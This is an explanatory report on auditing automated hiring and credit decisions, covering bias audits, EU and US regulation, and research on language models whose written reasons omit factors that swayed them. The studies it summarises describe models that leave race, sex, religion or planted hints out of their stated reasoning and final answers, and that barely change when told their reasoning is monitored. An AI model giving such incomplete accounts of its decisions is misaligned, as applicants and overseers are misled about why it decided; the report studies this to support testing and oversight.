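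Few employers appear to publish audits. Lucas Wright and colleagues had students search the websites of 391 employers, and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law requires employers to give candidates. The rest may not have broken the law, because employers decide for themselves whether a tool influences decisions enough for the law to apply, and an outsider can't tell an employer with no such tool from one that has ignored the rules. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the city department responsible for enforcement had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

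An impact ratio also doesn't identify the decisions or features responsible for a disparity. To find them, Barach proposes scoring a candidate, changing any protected characteristics and known proxies to the values of the favoured group, and scoring the candidate again. If the result changes from rejection to acceptance, a person should review the decision. The method needs only two queries per candidate.

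Barach's test on US census records, which treated an income above $50,000 as success, produced a finding that bears directly on lists of factors. A bias score based on the share of each attribution that came from protected features was worse than guessing at identifying the decisions those features had changed, with an AUC of 0.265. The share doesn't account for how close a candidate is to the cut-off, so it can be large for someone with no chance of acceptance, even though a small share can be decisive for someone near the cut-off. The size of the change in score did much better, with an AUC of 0.963. That figure is less impressive than it looks, because the two scores used to calculate the change also determine which decisions count as changed.

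The method finds only the proxies that the auditor has listed in advance. At the invented lender, an auditor would find no bias without already suspecting length of employment. In Barach's own test, correcting the flagged decisions raised the impact ratio substantially but not to 0.8, because features treated as merit also carried information about protected groups. An audit of individual decisions can therefore supplement the comparison between groups but not replace it.

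### Confidential review in Europe

Under the CJEU's ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, European authorities and courts can examine a formula or a profile in confidence when a company claims a trade secret. This answers the usual objection to revealing more than a few factors.

In this review, however, the authority or court only weighs one person's right of access against the interests of the company and other people. It could conclude that the phone customer had received a proper explanation without learning whether the scoring system disadvantaged women or migrants. Data protection authorities could use their wider investigative powers under the GDPR to request records for the whole population, but the ruling doesn't require them to do so whenever someone asks for an explanation.

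### Guidance for US bank examiners

US bank examiners can see a bank's models, data and documents, which is enough access to run most of these tests. Federal guidance on how they should use that access changed twice in 2026.

In April the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, joined the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation in replacing their 2011 guidance on managing model risk. The new guidance, summarised in the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), covers how banks should develop and validate models, including how to check whether a model is conceptually sound and whether its predictions match what happens. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It contains no enforceable standards, and banks will not face supervisory criticism for departing from it. The OCC also withdrew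 its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models, which had an appendix on compliance.

The April guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which can act on its own. An opinion article in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), criticized the exclusion for leaving bankers to work out many of the answers themselves. Better Markets wanted the exclusion reversed, arguing that it covered the riskiest and least understood systems.

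The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with a framework for examiners, which it announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026), titled after the agency's new term for AI. The framework covers credit decisions, among other uses, but the April principles still apply to models that are neither generative nor agentic. An ordinary XGBoost credit model therefore falls mainly under the April guidance.

Under the framework, controls should depend less on a system's technical sophistication than on the possible consequences of a failure, how much the system does by itself and how closely people oversee it. For example, a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts. Examiners should treat AI as something that can increase existing risks, such as credit and compliance risk, and not as a separate category. According to the law firm Morrison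 Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework acknowledges that AI can make an outcome harder to explain and leaves banks' legal duties unchanged. It creates no new requirements for banks, but Schroeder (2026) reports in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* that banks typically follow such guidance closely even though it isn't binding.

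Better Markets criticised the framework later that month. Its three main complaints, as reported in NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), were that the framework ignores the risk that a model will reject creditworthy people without a clear reason, omits the principle that directors and senior managers are ultimately responsible for a bank's risks, and is inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk.

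The first complaint is a fair criticism of what the framework requires, although the framework does mention the problem of explaining outcomes. The second is too strong if it means that the framework leaves directors out. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, a bank's board and senior management "may" set limits on AI risk and name the executives accountable for it, so their role is optional. The same passage gives some support to the third complaint, because under another part of the framework, banks need not define a separate appetite for AI risk.

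In a broader report that month, Better Markets called for a guaranteed explanation of every adverse credit decision made with AI and independent audits of lending models. US applicants already have a right to such explanations under Regulation B. Independent audits would be a larger change, because neither OCC document requires a bank to let an outside auditor test its models or to publish approval rates that others could use to look for a proxy.

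## When a language model makes the decision and gives the reasons

Scorecards and boosted trees work from a fixed list of features. A large language model, which learns from text and answers in text, can read a CV or a loan file without anyone first converting it into features. Anything in the file can affect its decision, including a first name, a college or the tone of a cover letter, so nobody can list every feature in advance or assign each one a reason code.

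A language model can also write reasons for its own decisions. A lender could paste them into a refusal letter, but Regulation B would still require the letter to describe the factors the lender actually considered.

Information about those factors can come from three sources. The model can state its reasons, either in a chain of thought (reasoning it writes before answering) or in an explanation afterwards. An attribution method can estimate how much each word or passage contributed to the decision. A tester can also look for causes directly, by changing the file and rerunning the model or by examining the model's internal activity. Stated reasons are the easiest to produce and read, so much of the research checks them against causes that testers have found or planted.

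### Changing one detail

The basic test is to change one detail in a file, then check whether the decision changes and whether the stated reasons mention that detail. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) give an example with two loan applications that differ only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 refused one and approved the other, without citing religion as a reason in either case. It discussed the same debt-to-income ratio both times, but treated it as disqualifying in the refusal and as outweighed by good credit in the approval.

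One such pair proves little, because a language model can give different answers to the same file on different runs. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore test many files and count the changed decisions in each direction. D⁺ is the number of files that the model approves with the detail and refuses without it, and D⁻ is the number for which the reverse happens. Chance should produce about as many of each, so a clear imbalance is evidence that the detail matters. Its size is:

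effect = (D⁺ − D⁻) / number of files

Across 2,500 applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved people with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often. Arcuschin and colleagues call a factor unverbalized if the model cites it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed. The model cited religion in 12.4% of those cases, so religion counts as unverbalized.

The researchers had another language model read 30 files and propose details that might matter, so that they would not test only the commonly suspected factors. They checked the method by writing biases into a model's instructions. The method detected 85% of the biases they had told the model to hide, and did not wrongly flag any they had told it to state. It can still miss a factor that no person or model thinks to propose.

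### Hints that models used but did not mention

Researchers first ran this kind of test on quiz questions, where they could easily introduce a cause for the model's answer. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues added misleading cues to prompts, for example by putting the correct answer to every sample question in the same position. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts that the cues swayed the models' answers, but the models' reasoning did not mention them.

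In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought. They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions. A hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was not strongly linked to model size. It also varied by type of hint and was 79.4% for a stolen answer key, 53.9% for a professor's opinion, and 35.5% for a claim that the model had given the same answer before.

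These rates depend on the test and on how responses are judged, so they don't reliably estimate how often an explanation is complete. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its earlier result, probably in part because the hints were more explicit and the test used a looser standard for what counted as acknowledging them. Judging the same responses by another method raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%.

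Young's comparison of the reasoning with the final answer matters more to applicants, who would normally see only the answer. By a rough keyword count, 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that models suppress this information, though a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway.

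A model that assesses applications may also fetch documents for itself. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models, including recent ones such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, clues to a user's opinions, for instance on politics. When an answer followed the user's opinion, every model was less likely to record its decision to do so if the clue came from a retrieved document than if it was in the user's message. The gap ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. All the models also recorded the decision less often when they had to infer the opinion from raw material such as emails. Telling them that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap between documents and messages by at most 7 points.

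A loan file resembles the study's harder conditions, since a bank statement contains clues to a good deal about a person that it doesn't state directly. But the study's clues were about the user's own views, so its results do not show how often models leave an applicant's traits out of their reasons.

### Race and sex in simulated hiring

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked models to choose candidates for interview from real CVs, with the names changed to signal race and sex. Every prompt told the model not to discriminate. With simple prompts, the differences between groups were small. When the prompts included realistic details, such as a company's name, location and description of its culture, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points. The differences consistently favored Black over White candidates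 and women over men.

Asking for reasons could change the decisions. Three commercial models showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models had to reason first, but returned when the prompt also limited acceptance to the top 10% of candidates.

Where gaps remained, Karvonen and Marks searched the written reasoning with keywords and a second language model, and found no mention of race or sex. They then examined Claude 4 Sonnet with its reasoning mode on, in a setting where it interviewed Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often. For 63 CVs, the decision changed with the demographic signal, with no acknowledgment of this in the reasoning. Some of those decisions may have changed by chance, but chance probably does not explain the whole gap.

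Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on the same kind of hiring task and on invented loan applications. The table shows some of the effects that mostly went uncited in the models' reasoning.

| Decision | What the models favored | Models affected, of seven | Difference in acceptance rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | Female candidates | 5 | 2.8–5.1 |
| Interview | Signs that a candidate is Black | 5 | 2.7–5.1 |
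| Loan | Female applicants | 5 | 1.5–2.8 |
| Loan | Signs of good English | 3 | 2.1–4.8 |
| Loan | A formal tone | 2 | 3.3–4.4 |

An applicant would struggle to guess that a casual tone had counted against them, and no item on a lender's usual checklist covers tone.

An explanation can also mention a factor without presenting it as a reason for the decision. Grok 4.1 Fast's explanations mentioned demographic details far more often than the other models' did, but in loan decisions they sometimes described those details as irrelevant. The test counts this as citing the factor, even though a reader would conclude that the factor had played no part.

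These effects also vary between generations of models. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or White Americans. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, chose only the White candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. None of the 13 later models significantly favored White names, and nine favored Black names, by up to 3.01 percentage points. GPT-5.4 mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or sex. An employer therefore has to repeat the test whenever it changes models.

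The same trait can also have opposite effects on different outputs. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made male and female versions of 2,484 CVs with identical qualifications. The models gave the male versions higher salary estimates on average, by 1% to 3%, in all ten combinations of model and assigned role. A woman could be more likely to get an interview but receive a lower offer, and she could learn nothing about one output from the reasons for the other. The versions differed in pronouns and descriptive words as well as names, so the study does not show which cue mattered.

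### Editing a model's internal activity

Karvonen and Marks also looked for race and sex inside models whose internals they could inspect. As a model reads, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for texts about Black and White people and used the difference between the averages to define a direction, u. They then moved every activation v to the midpoint between the two groups along that direction:

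v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v·u is the activation's position along the direction, and b is the midpoint. For example, if one group averaged 4 and the other 2, the edit would set every activation's position to 3. The researchers did the same for sex.

The edit reduced the gaps in interview rates to under 1 point in most cases and under 2.5 in all. The models' scores on a general-knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

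This method can also test a suspected proxy. In one experiment, the CVs listed membership of a college's alumni network instead of a name. Models favored candidates from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown and Emory. They might have been reacting to a college's prestige or location, but the edit for race also reduced this gap. Because the researchers had built that edit from separate texts without these colleges, the result is good evidence that the models were inferring race from the college. It isn't proof, because the direction could also carry other information correlated with race. An auditor would need the model's weights to repeat the check.

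### Attributing an answer to words and passages

Attribution methods can treat words or passages as features, for instance by deleting each one and measuring how the answer changes. As with correlated credit features, this can miss the influence of overlapping details. If a CV reveals a candidate's sex through a name, a pronoun and a women's sports team, deleting only one of them may barely change the answer because the other two still reveal it.

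When a model writes a chain of thought, its answer depends on both the file and the reasoning. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) uses gradients to compare their effects on the answer. It defines reasoning as faithful if information passes from the prompt through the reasoning to the answer, without a shortcut from prompt to answer. A biased decision could still pass this test. In the loan example, the refusal may well have followed from the model's reasoning about debt, while the sentence about religion affected how the model judged the debt.

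Experiments that remove steps from the reasoning give mixed results. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), removing steps changed the answers of three of four models in 28% to 35% of cases when the text contained conflicting cues, such as a review that criticised a film's acting but praised its story. The fourth model's answer changed at least 66% of the time on every task. A borderline loan file also contains conflicting evidence, so the model's written reasoning may affect the decision more than in an easy case. But *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) found that in most models, the step-by-step reasoning stayed nearly the same when the answer reversed, and only the final attribution changed.

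### Explaining alerts about insider threats

An exact attribution can also miss an influence, as a study of workplace monitoring shows. Angdembay (2026), in *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, examined language models that flag unusual activity by employees, who might for instance copy confidential files before leaving. The models learn from the logs of workers with no recorded misuse. Each day's score measures how badly the model predicts that day's log:

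score = average of −log p(next piece of text, given the text before it)

Because the score is an average, an analyst can split it exactly between the worker's profile, such as their department, and their behavior that day. Counting only the behavior made the score better at telling a worker's days of misuse from their normal days, raising the AUC from 0.68 to 0.85. But the profile still influenced the behavior part of the score. When Angdembay swapped in another worker's profile, the model predicted the same behavior less well.

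Explanations of these alerts often name patterns in the model's activations. Angdembay picked the five patterns most active on days of misuse compared with a reference group. As with Shapley values, changing the reference group could replace much of the list. Removing the five patterns made the model worse at predicting behavior, so the model did use them. However, the effect was no greater on days of misuse than on normal days, so there is little support for calling the patterns signs of misuse.

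The tester measures the patterns' effect by comparing their removal with a control edit that is as similar as possible but leaves the patterns in place. Which edit is most similar depends on the distance measure, as does the smallest change in a counterfactual. Angdembay looked for the adjustment to the measure that would most weaken the result. In 33 of 34 runs, an adjustment no larger than 18% of the distance between two standard measures removed at least 58% of the effect. Random adjustments of the same size mostly left the effect intact, so an ordinary robustness check would have missed the problem.

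Angdembay could not run the comparison for many cases. The table covers four detectors, each tested on 600 days of activity or less.

| Detector and data | Testable cases | No valid control | Removing the patterns did nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, simulated company logs | 3 | 597 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, real login records | 240 | 354 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, logs from a staged competition, first training run | 359 | 6 | 235 |
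| Same model and logs, second training run | 76 | 1 | 523 |

An employer could still print the five patterns next to any of these alerts. For 597 of the Llama detector's 600 cases, nobody could have used this method to check whether the patterns mattered. In the second run on the competition logs, the patterns had no effect on the scores in 523 cases, so they could not have explained them. The two competition detectors differed only in the random seed used in training. Angdembay recommends reporting which cases an explanation cannot cover. The study used fairly small models, much of its data was simulated, and it did not examine how analysts use the explanations.

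### When stated reasons are worth using

Despite these failures, stated reasons can contain real information about a model. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether they help an observer predict what the model will do next. A model first judged a profile, for example whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other language models then predicted its answer for a real profile that differed in one or two details, with and without the explanation. The researchers measured the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

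gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For instance, if an explanation raised accuracy from 80% to 86%, the gain would be 30%. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and versions of Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%.

Some of this help came from information the model had about itself. The gain fell when the researchers substituted an explanation from a different model that had given the same answer, even when that model was stronger. The drop was small, from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family and less for the others, so most of the benefit came from reasoning that another capable model could have supplied.

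Between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five observers. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it preferred not to intervene. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men.

These results are compatible with the hiring experiments, because an explanation can describe the main factors accurately and still omit a small, unlawful one. If an applicant's sex changes 3% of decisions, an explanation that omits sex can still predict the other 97% well. Arcuschin and colleagues also found many influences that did appear in the models' explanations, such as how near a candidate lived to the job.

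The claim that stated reasons are more useful than attributions has less support. Mayne and colleagues point out that stated reasons are easy to read, allow follow-up questions, and can describe how factors combine. For example, a stated reason could be that a high debt ratio would have been acceptable with a longer work history, which a list of weighted words could not express. But the main experiments compared stated reasons with other models' explanations, not with attributions. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing faithfulness tests do not suit models' explanations of themselves, partly because answers and explanations vary between runs.

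The evidence for relying on stated reasons is strongest when profiles are short and list explicit facts, and the reader wants a general idea of how the model decides. The average gain was 43% on a diabetes dataset but only 6% on moral dilemmas. The evidence is much weaker for long files, for traits the model has to infer, and for any claim that the reasons are complete.

A lender can check a stated reason before sending it. If the model gives a high debt-to-income ratio as a reason, the lender can lower the ratio in the file, run the model several times and see whether it approves the loan more often. To find a reason that the model left out, the lender needs to run paired tests on many files.
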